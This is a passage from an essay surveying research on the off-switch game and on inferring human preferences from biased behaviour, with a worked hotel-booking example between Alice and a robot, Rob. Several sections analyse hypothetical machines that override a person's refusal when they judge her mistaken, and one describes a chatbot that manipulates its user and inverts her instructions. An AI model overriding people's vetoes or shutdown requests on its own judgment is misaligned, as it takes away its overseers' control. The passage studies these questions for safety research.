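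The argument also does not depend on the figure of 1.2 per cent. Neth observes that if Rob is sufficiently confident, any chance of a misleading answer is enough to make him book without asking. If the range ran from −1 to 99, for example, a chance of about one in 10,000 would be enough.

Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice, since he satisfies all the assumptions of Good's theorem on free information, but the theorem does not guarantee that her answer will change what he does. With ε at 2 per cent, deferring is worth 39.68, while hearing her answer and then choosing is worth 40, because he would book either way. He would override a refusal even though it would be sincere about 84 per cent of the time, because obeying a sincere refusal would leave her only 5 better off on average, while obeying a mistaken one would leave her 45 worse off.

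Neth considers the objection, defended by Milli and colleagues, that Rob is right to do this. He grants that Rob is rational. An outside observer could also approve of Rob's reasoning if his prior is reasonable, but the same reasoning can look very bad if his prior is strange. The off-switch game was attractive because designers cannot write down a correct reward function, and a machine that always deferred would not need one. But when a person's answers can mislead the machine, whether it defers depends on its prior over human preferences, and Neth thinks a correct prior is presumably as hard to specify as a correct reward function.

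The two hotel examples show how much Rob's decision depends on his prior. Suppose the hotel is worth −8 to Alice, and her answers mislead 2 per cent of the time. A Rob whose beliefs run from −40 to 60 asks her, because deferring is worth about 17.5 to him and booking only 10, and she stops him 98 times in 100. A Rob whose beliefs run from −10 to 90 books the room without asking, although Alice would have given the same answer.

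Neth does not argue in detail that a prior is as hard to specify as a reward function, and in one respect a prior is easier, because later evidence can correct a poor one, whereas a machine with a fixed reward function has no reason to revise it. That helps only if the evidence arrives before the machine does something irreversible. Neth borrows a case from Russell in which a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob were confident enough in the plan and slightly doubted people's answers, Rob would carry it out without asking. Neth adds that a single case like this could be catastrophic, so it isn't enough for machines to defer nearly always. He also sees no good reason to expect failures to be extremely rare, because people often send misleading signals about what they want.

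Russell and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply, although Neth presented the argument at a workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre. The closest thing to an answer is *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, in which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study how a robot's initial beliefs can make it impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape and interprets the person's moves as if she were working alone, she cannot stop it from building that shape. If it instead assumes that she chooses her moves to inform it, a single move can reveal the right shape, whatever the robot believed beforehand.

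This removes the dependence on the prior, but only in the limit of a perfectly rational person, and only in games where she can signal each possible goal without giving up any value. If her moves are noisy, the prior matters again. The robot can disregard its prior only because it trusts her choices completely, and a biased person's choices are not reliable enough for that.

Neth presents the problem as a dilemma for any proof that a machine will defer or be beneficial. Strong assumptions make interesting proofs possible, but real machines may not meet them. The off-switch theorem, for example, assumes that the machine maximizes expected utility, is certain that it will revise its beliefs by the standard rule, and has perfect access to what people prefer. Yet exact belief revision is computationally intractable, and a machine that gives special weight to worst cases may prefer not to receive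 information that could mislead it. Weaker assumptions cover more machines, but much less can be proved from them. Neth allows that some set of assumptions might be weak enough to fit real machines and strong enough for an interesting proof, but he doubts that anyone knows enough about future AI systems to say.

### Benefit and control

Those who say a machine should overrule a badly mistaken person treat deference as a means to her benefit. But people may also want to be able to stop a machine whether or not they are right. Carey returned to this distinction in *Human Control* (2023), written with Tom Everitt of DeepMind. They call a machine beneficial if the human's expected utility is at least zero, which they treat as neutral, and obedient if it shuts down whenever she asks.

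An obedient machine is beneficial under two further conditions. The person must be vigilant, meaning she asks for a shutdown whenever letting the machine continue would be worse for her than stopping it. The machine must be cautious, meaning that shutting it down never leaves her below the neutral level on average. A cautious machine can also be beneficial if it works out for itself when it ought to stop. Carey and Everitt say that CIRL is meant to produce this second kind of machine.

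Carey and Everitt illustrate the difference with a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks. It has worked out what she values, so it still shuts down whenever that would be best for her. But if her values changed and she simply wanted the chatbot to obey her, it would go on inverting her instructions, and she would be better off without it. Carey and Everitt prove that a machine protects people against such changes only if it is obedient and ensures that they are vigilant.

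A machine that overrules a biased person can still benefit her, but she loses control over it. The benefit depends on the machine having a sound prior, reward function and model of her errors. Those assumptions are not clearly more plausible than the assumption that she is nearly rational, and nobody could fully check them without knowing what she really prefers.

The toddler example makes giving up control look more attractive than it usually is. Stopping the car in moving traffic may hurt her, so it fails the test of caution, whereas refusing a hotel leaves Alice where she was. Even the Alice who approves only hotels worth more than 50 is vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, since she refuses every hotel that would be bad for her, along with many good ones. An obedient Rob would earn her 5.5 on average instead of 10. Many people might accept that loss of 4.5 to keep the power to stop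 Rob in case he has a sign error.

Vigilance is therefore a weaker requirement than near-rationality, because it allows any number of unnecessary refusals, though it rules out the opposite bias. If Alice is overconfident and approves hotels she will regret, she is not vigilant, and if Rob obeys her, she stays in control but ends up worse off. Carey and Everitt also concede that vigilance and caution are defined by the person's true utility function, so a designer who could measure them exactly would already know the utility function the machine was supposed to learn.

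## Letting the machine be uncertain about how people err

Another reply rejects the objection's fourth premise. Rob can start out unsure how Alice errs, just as he is unsure what she wants, and use her behaviour to learn about both.

### Updating on preferences and errors together

Suppose Rob sees Alice do a₁ in situation s₁, a₂ in situation s₂, and so on. By Bayes' rule, his beliefs should become

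P(θ, m | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(θ, m) × P(a₁ | s₁, θ, m) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, θ, m)

The parts have the following meanings:

- θ is what Alice wants, and m is a human model, such as "she is rational" or "she refuses any hotel worth less than 50 to her".
- P(θ, m) is the prior, the probability Rob gives to each combination of preferences and errors before he has seen her do anything.
- P(a | s, θ, m) is the likelihood, the chance that a person who wants θ and errs in the way m describes would do a in situation s.
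- The left-hand side is the posterior, Rob's new probability for each combination. The sign ∝ means that he rescales the results so that they add up to one.

A machine that assumes noisy rationality fixes m and updates only θ. If Rob updates both, a refusal can lower his estimate of both the hotel and Alice's judgement. When he decides whether to defer, he averages over all combinations of m and θ.

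The update only moves probability between combinations that Rob considered possible at the start, so its success depends on which human models the designer put in the prior.

### Two possible Alices

Suppose Rob gives probability q to Alice being the biased person who approves only hotels worth more than 50 to her, and 1 − q to her being rational. His beliefs about the hotel again run evenly from −40 to 60. Deferring is worth 5.5 if she is biased and 18 if she is rational, so on average it is worth

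5.5q + 18(1 − q) = 18 − 12.5q

Booking outright is worth 10 in either case, so Rob should ask as long as q is below 0.64.

If q is 0.5, deferring is worth 11.75, and Rob asks. Suppose Alice refuses. The update then runs as follows:

| Possibility | Before asking | Chance that she would refuse | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, and the hotel is bad for her | 20% | 100% | 31% |
| Rational, and the hotel is good for her | 30% | 0% | 0% |
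| Biased, and the hotel is bad for her | 20% | 100% | 31% |
| Biased, and the hotel is worth 0 to 50 | 25% | 100% | 38% |
| Biased, and the hotel is worth more than 50 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Rob now puts the probability that the hotel is bad for her at 62 per cent, up from 40, and the probability that she is biased at 69 per cent, up from 50. At these probabilities, the hotel she refused is worth about −2.7 to her on average, so he was right to give her the veto.

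The next evening Rob considers a different hotel that he knows just as little about. With q at 0.69, deferring is worth only about 9.3. If he looks no further than this one hotel, he books it without asking.

This conclusion is hasty because a perfectly rational Alice would have refused the first hotel four times in ten. Once Rob stops asking, he gets no more answers, so his suspicion stays at 69 per cent. A rational Alice then gets 10 from each hotel instead of 18.

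Rob does better if he plans ahead. Suppose there are two hotels still to come. Booking both is worth 20. Asking about the first is worth about 0.65 less on average than booking it, but there is a 25 per cent chance that Alice approves. If she does, q falls to 0.27, and asking about the second hotel is worth 14.6. If she refuses, he books the second, which is worth 10. Asking about the first is therefore worth about 20.5 in total, so he should ask. Her answers are worth more when he plans ahead because any bias she has will also affect later choices.

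If Alice really is biased, planning ahead only delays the point at which Rob stops deferring to her. Each refusal multiplies the odds of bias by 2.25 and each approval divides them by 6, but she refuses nine proposals in ten, so after enough answers Rob becomes almost certain that she is biased. He is then right to think that booking serves her better, and the objection's fifth premise applies again. Rob's uncertainty about Alice's errors, like his uncertainty about her preferences, protects her veto only while it lasts.

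Uncertainty also doesn't let Rob preserve both deference and benefit in the meantime, so he hedges between the two losses. While q is 0.5 and he is still asking, a biased Alice gets 5.5 on average from a hotel that would have given her 10 if he had simply booked it.

When he knows more about the hotel, a much smaller suspicion of bias is also enough to stop him asking. In the example where his beliefs run from −10 to 90, deferring is worth 40.5 − 12.5q and booking is worth 40, so he stops asking once q passes 0.04. If he starts with a 2 per cent suspicion of bias, a single refusal raises it to 11 per cent, above that threshold.

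All this assumes that Alice is one of the two people Rob has in mind. Suppose her threshold is 35. She approves one proposal in four, and deferring to her is worth about 11.9, so Rob ought to keep asking. But an approval rate of one in four fits a threshold of 50 better than it fits perfect rationality, so he grows more confident that her threshold is 50 and stops asking. Adding every possible threshold to his prior would solve this case, but it would not help with an Alice who refuses hotels worth more than 40. She approves 40 per cent of proposals, as would someone with a threshold of 20, but deferring to her is worth 8, compared with 16 for the other person.

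### Inference over a list of biases

Before the off-switch game appeared, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had applied this kind of joint inference to a simulated person choosing where to eat (*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, 2015). Their joint prior covered her utilities for the restaurants, her beliefs about which were open, how strongly she discounted the future, how noisy her choices were, and her type. The type specified whether she discounted the future at all and, if so, whether she foresaw her own temptations.

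They used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. A person who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. A "naive" person doesn't expect this reversal, while a "sophisticated" one expects it and plans accordingly.

In one episode, the person takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Simply preferring doughnuts doesn't explain this well, because another branch of the doughnut shop was nearer to where she started. The program inferred that either her choices were very noisy or she was naive. If she was naive, she valued the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the shop when she passed it.

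In another test, the person chose doughnuts on two outings and the café on one. The program put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59, while a version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three outings to 50 people, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café.

The agreement is modest evidence, since the human figure has a margin of error of seven points either way, which includes an even split. The comparison is also with onlookers, who may share the program's mistakes, and Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard as a priority. They allowed for false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting and random noise, and treated all values of each quantity within fixed limits as equally likely. A program with this prior would have to attribute a framing effect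 to one of those three.

Research on the off-switch game has allowed for a narrower range of human errors. In the signalling game of Benavoli and colleagues, the machine also jointly updates its estimates of the human's utility function and the noise in her choices, but the game includes only random errors of a known typical size.

Listing more biases doesn't guarantee that a program can detect them from behaviour. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) studied drivers who pay too much or too little attention to particular objects. They gave the program the driver's true reward function, so it only had to find the biases. They simulated 1,000 drivers, each with a different mixture of tendencies to notice or ignore traffic cones, ice and parked cars, and recorded 125 drives by each.

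The program recovered the less consequential biases, such as ignoring cones, more accurately than the potentially serious ones, such as ignoring parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was ten times the penalty for hitting a cone. This gave the simulated drivers such a strong reason to notice parked cars that a bias toward ignoring them often made no difference to how they drove. A bias hidden in this way does little harm in the situations observed, but Rob could not count on that in new ones. His task would also be harder than the program's, because he doesn't know Alice's reward function.

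### How much a known bias reveals

In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found that a machine that understands a person's bias can learn her preferences more easily than if she were perfectly rational. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including myopia, optimism and random noise, in 20 small, randomly generated decision problems. In each problem, a robot that knew the person's exact irrationality had to work out which of 64 reward functions she had. For every kind except their version of loss aversion, at least one degree of irrationality made this easier than perfect rationality did.

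A rational person may behave the same way whatever she wants. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, so watching them taught the robot almost nothing about what they wanted. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. Watching them removed about half of the robot's uncertainty.

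The same effect appears in the hotel example if Rob knows that Alice refuses every hotel worth less than 10 to her. He would then expect her to approve exactly half of his proposals, and he would learn slightly more from her answers than from those of a rational Alice, who approves 60 per cent. But deferring to her would be worth 17.5 instead of 18. A known bias can make a person's behaviour a better guide to her preferences while making her veto less valuable, so the finding does more to show that a machine can benefit biased people than that it will defer to them.

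A machine with the wrong model of humans can do very badly. Chan, Critch and Dragan found that when a robot assumed noisy rationality about people who were systematically irrational, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. A robot that knew the kind of bias but misjudged its strength often avoided most of this damage. Even a robot that mistook one kind of myopia for another did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A machine that has to spread its belief over many models may therefore need only a roughly correct one, but that model still has to be among those it considers.

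*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) contains a related positive result about people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. Such a person's preferences are defined by how she weighs one type of mistake against the other, such as booking a bad hotel against missing a good one. Under certain conditions, an observer can learn this weighting exactly even if she decides suboptimally, and learning it is easier when the decisions are more uncertain. The proof covers separate decisions, not plans that unfold over time.

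Chan, Critch and Dragan used simulated people because they had no way to check the answers with real ones. An experimenter could ask volunteers for their true reward functions, but those reports might be biased too, and the experimenter could not tell from the results.

### Learning the bias from data

Psychologists have not catalogued every human bias, so any list a designer writes will be incomplete. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a machine could instead learn how a person plans. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and still finishes late. A machine that recognized her overoptimism about time would infer that she wanted to finish earlier. If it instead attributed her behaviour to a preference for immediate rewards, it might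 conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce a person's planning. The network took a map and a reward function and produced the actions the person would choose. The machine could then look for the reward function that would make the network produce the person's observed actions.

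With no further assumptions this cannot work, since some way of planning will make any reward function fit any behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and added one of two further assumptions:

- the machine knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, and can learn her biases there before it turns to the others;
- the machine doesn't know what she wants in any task, but she is close to optimal, so the network can start as an optimal planner and adjust from there.

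They tested both versions on 12 simulated people moving around small grids. One acted optimally, five had biases such as myopia or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The score was the reward the machine could earn for the person by acting on its conclusions, as a share of the maximum.

| How the machine modelled the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| It assumed that she was optimal | 67.0% |
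| It assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| It learned her planning from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| It learned her planning without known rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| It learned her planning without known rewards or an optimal start | 2.6% |

Learning the bias was better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the network was an imperfect planner. For an optimal person, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1 per cent, while the network that had learned from known rewards scored 86.9. The exact algorithm also did better than the learned networks with all five biased people who were not noisy, even though it wrongly treated them as optimal, but it scored below 10 per cent with some of the noisy people. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need a mixture of learning and built-in knowledge of human biases.

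The last row of the table shows that, without the optimal start, the network found nearly worthless reward functions but became better at predicting behaviour. It predicted 72 per cent of the optimal person's actions on new maps, compared with 64 per cent for the network that had started from an optimal planner. Evans and colleagues had described the same danger in the case of a man who smokes every day but wishes he could quit. A machine could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what he values. Accurate predictions therefore do not prove that Rob has separated Alice's bias from her preferences.

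Assuming that Alice is close to optimal answers the objection less well, because it brings back near-rationality in a weaker form. Assuming that Rob knows what she wants in some tasks is more promising, because some goals are obvious. If she is looking for her keys, Rob can see how she goes wrong without any theory of her deeper preferences. But he then has to assume that she makes the same kind of mistake when she chooses a hotel. Shah and colleagues call this assumption of a constant bias very strong, and think people probably have different biases for different tasks.

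### Human models learned from real people

Much of the theory of assistance games avoids this problem by specifying how the human plays. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, proves the first efficient learning guarantee for assistance games that the same two players repeat many times. Over enough rounds, the players' average payoff approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best joint plan would have earned, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. But the proof supplies algorithms for both the human and the assistant, so the guarantee covers only people who follow the algorithm they are given, not people with biases of their own. Hadfield-Menell had told Filan that designers cannot control the human's strategy, which depends on her biology, training and upbringing.

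Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that an inaccurate human model may still be useful. They argue that a robot which treats a person's moves as deliberate signals, even when she doesn't mean them that way, responds to her more readily and so gives her more control over the outcome. This would be a reason to choose a human model for the control it gives people rather than for its accuracy. But if the person is biased, such a robot will follow her biased refusals too.

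In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), again including Russell and Dragan, instead learned their human model from real people. They built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft, in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, then simulates possible continuations to decide what to do.

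To train such an assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated human, and they compared eight. Two learned to build houses by maximizing reward, one in a way that approximates noisy rationality. Three imitated recordings of five real people over 18 building sessions. The last three combined imitation with planning. The model that approximates noisy rationality predicted real people's actions worst. It was also too efficient, completing 99 per cent of a house in ten minutes, while real people completed 80 per cent. The best imitators predicted actions well but completed only about 41 per cent, because their small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a combined model, which predicted actions nearly as well as the imitators and completed 75 per cent.

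They then tested the resulting assistant with new human players, who built the same house with different helpers. Players rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with it than when they built alone. When it had made the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

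This is the best evidence so far that a machine can learn how real people depart from rationality and use this to help them. It is less clear that the assistant is uncertain about human errors in the sense this reply requires. Laidlaw and colleagues trained it against one fixed human model. They note that this model has a memory and may therefore represent a mixture of people with different skill levels, but the assistant keeps no explicit probabilities for different biases. It can anticipate only the errors that five people made while building houses and any that the planning component adds.

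Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the method might extend to chatbots. Designers would collect descriptions of tasks people might want done and prompt a language model to play a person with one of those tasks. They could also train this model further on real conversations. A second language model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The range of biases would then depend on how faithfully the first model imitates human mistakes.

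In both Minecraft and the proposed chatbot training, the designers know the goal in advance. The five people whose play Laidlaw and colleagues recorded saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint over the game, so anyone could tell which of their blocks were mistakes. Rob isn't shown what Alice wants from a hotel. In the example with q, he could learn about her bias only because he already knew how her hotel values were distributed. Without that knowledge, he couldn't have told the biased Alice from a rational one who valued every hotel at 50 less, since both would give exactly the same answers.

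## Why behaviour alone cannot separate bias from preference

### Two Alices who give the same answers

Suppose Rob doesn't know how much Alice values hotels in general and considers two possibilities. She may be the biased Alice of the earlier examples, who values hotels at anything from −40 to 60 but approves only those worth more than 50 to her. Or she may be perfectly rational and value every hotel at 50 less, so her range runs from −90 to 10 and she approves any hotel worth more than zero to her. In both cases, she values the motel at zero.

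A hotel worth 55 to the biased Alice is worth 5 to the rational one, and both approve it. A hotel worth 30 to the biased Alice is worth −20 to the rational one, and both refuse it. Each approves one proposal in ten, and always the same one. If the bias affects only whether Alice will pay for a hotel at all, asking her to choose between two hotels doesn't help either, because both Alices rank the hotels in the same order. But they need opposite treatment from Rob:

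| What Rob does | Average value to the biased Alice | Average value to the rational Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Books without asking | 10 | −40 |
| Asks and obeys the answer | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Leaves her in the motel | 0 | 0 |

Every answer is equally likely from either Alice, so Rob's updates never change q, the probability that she is biased. Booking is better than asking only if q is above 0.9. If q starts at 0.5, Rob will ask every night, and a biased Alice will get 5.5 from each hotel instead of 10. If q starts at 0.95, he will book every night, and no number of refusals would change that. A rational Alice will then lose an average of 40 each time.

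When Rob knew how Alice's hotel values were distributed, his uncertainty about her errors protected her veto only until he had learned enough about them. Here he never learns, so he will defer permanently if he starts with enough doubt, which depends entirely on the prior his designer gave him.

Many other Alices would give the same answers. One of them values every hotel at 20 less than the rational Alice does but is too ready to approve, so she accepts some hotels that leave her up to 20 worse off. Rob can learn from Alice's answers which hotels she will take, but not what the least attractive of those hotels is worth to her.

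### Splitting a person into wants and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person's behaviour as a policy π, which gives her action in every situation. A planner p maps a reward function R to a policy, so it contains all of her rationality and biases. An explanation of her behaviour is a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the machine has the whole policy and a perfect model of the environment.

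Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. Even complete knowledge of what a person does therefore cannot rule out anything she might want. Alice's answers, for example, fit all of the following explanations.

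| What Alice wants | How she plans | What Rob should do |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels, which are worth −40 to 60 to her | She refuses any worth less than 50 | Book |
| Nothing, since every outcome is worth zero to her | She gives fixed answers regardless of what she wants | Anything |
| To give exactly the answers she gives | She always does what she most wants at that moment | Let her go on answering |
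| To avoid giving the answers she gives | She always does what she least wants at that moment | Stop her from answering |
| The reverse of the top row, so that a hotel worth 30 there is worth −30 | She plans as if she wanted the opposite of what she wants | Leave her in the motel |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three explanations in the middle of this table degenerate. Nobody would believe them, but they fit the evidence perfectly.

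Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. First, adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change a person's preferences, so confusing such reward functions does no harm. (The two Alices do not differ in this way, because the motel is worth zero to both.) Second, two reward functions may make the same behaviour optimal in one environment, but a machine can tell them apart by watching a perfectly rational person in enough other environments. If the person may be irrational, watching her do more tasks will not necessarily help.

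Armstrong and Mindermann show that the possible losses are large by applying a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues on machines that receive corrupted rewards. Whatever the machine does, under some reward function it will fall short of the best outcome by at least half the largest shortfall that any behaviour could produce. Suppose a hotel is worth either 100 or −100 to Alice and Rob has no idea which. Whether or not he books it, she may lose 100. The best he can do is toss a coin, which limits the expected loss to 50. Asking Alice would not help, because he can already predict her answer but does not know how to interpret it.

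They connect this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. In the Bayesian update, that premise is the prior over human models. Without that prior, Rob cannot calculate how likely a refusal is if Alice likes the hotel.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this would rescue the machine. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and argue as follows:

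1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can recover the policy by applying one to the other, which adds very little to the program. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra symbols are enough to build each degenerate explanation from the policy. The degenerate explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.
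3. A few extra symbols also turn any explanation into its reverse, in which the person wants the opposite and plans backwards. The correct explanation and its reverse are therefore about equally short.

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by considering only languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, take few symbols.

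They also conjecture that any explanation people would accept is much longer than the degenerate ones. One reason they give is an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the size of every such effect for every person, and behaviour alone does not determine those sizes, because they are measured against what the person really wanted. If the conjecture is false, favouring simpler explanations might eliminate the degenerate ones, but the reversed explanation would still be as simple as the correct one.

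A designer could exclude the reversed explanation by making the modest assumption that people choose correctly more often than not, but some Alices with different preferences would still give the same answers. An Alice who approves only hotels worth more than 45 to her answers correctly 55 per cent of the time. Rob would still serve her better by booking, which is worth 10, than by asking, which is worth about 7.9. A rational Alice who values every hotel at 45 less gives the same answers, but booking leaves her 35 worse off on average.

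### Goal inference with unlimited data

In an earlier essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem, because a real machine would have far less to work with, and he considers even this version far from solved.

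Christiano argues that predictive accuracy, the usual measure of a model, is not enough here. A perfectly accurate model of Alice would only enable Rob to do what Alice would have done. To do better, Rob needs to know which parts of her behaviour to copy and which to discard, and a model can predict her behaviour accurately without distinguishing them. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair".

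Christiano doubts that specifying how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals will be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. He also thinks cognitive science may eventually show that the question was not well defined. If researchers asked what the human brain is optimizing, he expects the most likely answer would be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone wants a machine to pursue for them.

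He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He thinks inferring goals can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. The Minecraft assistant worked in such a narrow domain.

### What a wrong human model costs

Armstrong, Mindermann and Christiano all consider a machine with almost no built-in assumptions about people. A real designer would build in some assumptions, and those assumptions would be partly wrong, so it matters how much damage a partly wrong model of people does.

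In one simulation in *Human irrationality*, a person on a grid heads for a reward at the bottom although there is a larger one at the top. She does this because she looks no more than four steps ahead and cannot see the larger reward. A noisily rational person would do it only if the reward at the bottom were not much smaller, so a robot that assumes noisy rationality mistakes her short sight for a preference and infers that the two rewards are close in value.

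Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, if actions can vary continuously, a small error in the model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. The machine in their study estimates the preferences θ by maximum likelihood. For any set of observations and any assumed model, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model and whose most likely actions are exactly the ones observed, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible.

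Such a person is very contrived. Hong and colleagues construct her by changing her behaviour only at the exact actions that the machine happens to observe. In their example she chooses a number between 0 and 1, and has an enormous attraction to a tiny interval around the number she is seen to choose. They consider her unlikely to exist, and prove a more encouraging result for people whose behaviour responds smoothly to their preferences:

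expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average difference, measured by KL divergence, between how the person behaves and how the model predicts that someone with her preferences would behave, in the situations she actually encounters. The constant c is larger if her actions more clearly indicate one value of θ. Halving D halves the bound, so better human models guarantee better inferences.

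The smoothness condition (strong log-concavity) roughly means that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found that this condition fails even in a simple navigation problem.

They also apply the result to short-sightedness. In this case, D is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor, which is the weight a person gives to a reward one step later. The bound can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 for the person and 0.95 in the model, it allows D to be as high as 40.

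In experiments, errors in the human model did less harm than the bounds allow. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, underestimated chance or were still learning a task, and small errors in the human model never led to large errors about what these people wanted. They then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A machine that assumed near-perfect piloting misjudged where the pad was, and its estimate improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the imitation into its human model.

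This is good evidence that improving a human model is worthwhile when the goal is simple. The machine had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and the researchers knew the answer. They also improved its model by adding a copy of how the players actually behaved when pursuing a known goal, which a designer in the hotel case doesn't have.

Hong and colleagues also set aside the hardest problem by assuming identifiability, meaning that a machine with the correct human model would find exactly one θ that fits the data best. They call this assumption rather strong, but make it because they regard identifiability as a separate issue. For Rob, however, identifiability is connected to the accuracy of his human model. Suppose he assumes that Alice is rational. D is zero if she is, but large if she is biased, because a rational person with her preferences would then approve six hotels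 in ten and she approves one. Her answers are the same in both cases, so Rob cannot learn from them whether his model is perfect or very poor.

### Which errors a machine can tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) asks exactly which people a machine with unlimited data could misunderstand and still correctly infer what they want. The weaker of its two standards for a correct inference requires the inferred reward function to recommend the same best plans as the true one, while the stronger requires it to rank all plans in the same order. Rob needs the stronger standard to weigh a likely gain against a possible loss, as he does when deciding whether to ask.

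A machine that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no departures from it, even under the weaker standard. A machine that assumes noisy rationality is much more robust under that standard. It correctly identifies the best plans as long as the person takes every action occasionally and the best ones most often, even if she is far more erratic than the model predicts or erratic in a different pattern. Under the stronger standard, however, it tolerates errors only about the amount of noise.

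Even the weaker guarantee does not cover strong systematic bias. Suppose there is one hotel that Alice ought to accept but usually refuses. A machine that assumes noisy rationality will wrongly conclude that refusing is the right choice, because it is the one she makes most often.

Skalse and Abate also prove that nearly all natural human models fail both standards if they contain the wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions change the world. The discount rate result surprised them because researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose Alice multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.95 and Rob assumes 0.96. Rob calculates that a charge of 96 tonight and a refund of 100 tomorrow cancel out, so he can't learn from her behaviour whether her reward function includes such a pair. But Alice values the refund at only 95 tonight, so the pair leaves her 1 worse off. If the charge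 and refund were both a hundred times larger, they would still cancel out for Rob, but Alice would be 100 worse off.

In the 2022 paper, a reward function either met the standard exactly or failed it, and Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to nearly correct plans. The refund example shows that this cannot be true in general, unless something prevents Rob from attributing huge offsetting rewards to Alice. Skalse and Abate proposed measuring how far apart two reward functions are, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) followed up on that proposal. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate combine the exact and distance-based analyses and maintain that nobody will realistically eliminate ambiguity or misspecification, except possibly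 in very narrow domains.

Hong and colleagues found that a small error about short-sightedness does little harm, while Skalse and Abate proved that any error about the discount rate removes the guarantee. These results are compatible because the researchers made different assumptions about what people might want. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the machine was given everything about the person's goal except one number. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function that can be expressed in the environment. They note that some of their negative results can disappear if the designer restricts the possible reward functions, for example to those of people who care about only one event. Hong and colleagues' finding therefore depends on already knowing roughly what kind of thing the person wants.

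### Working back from flawed acts

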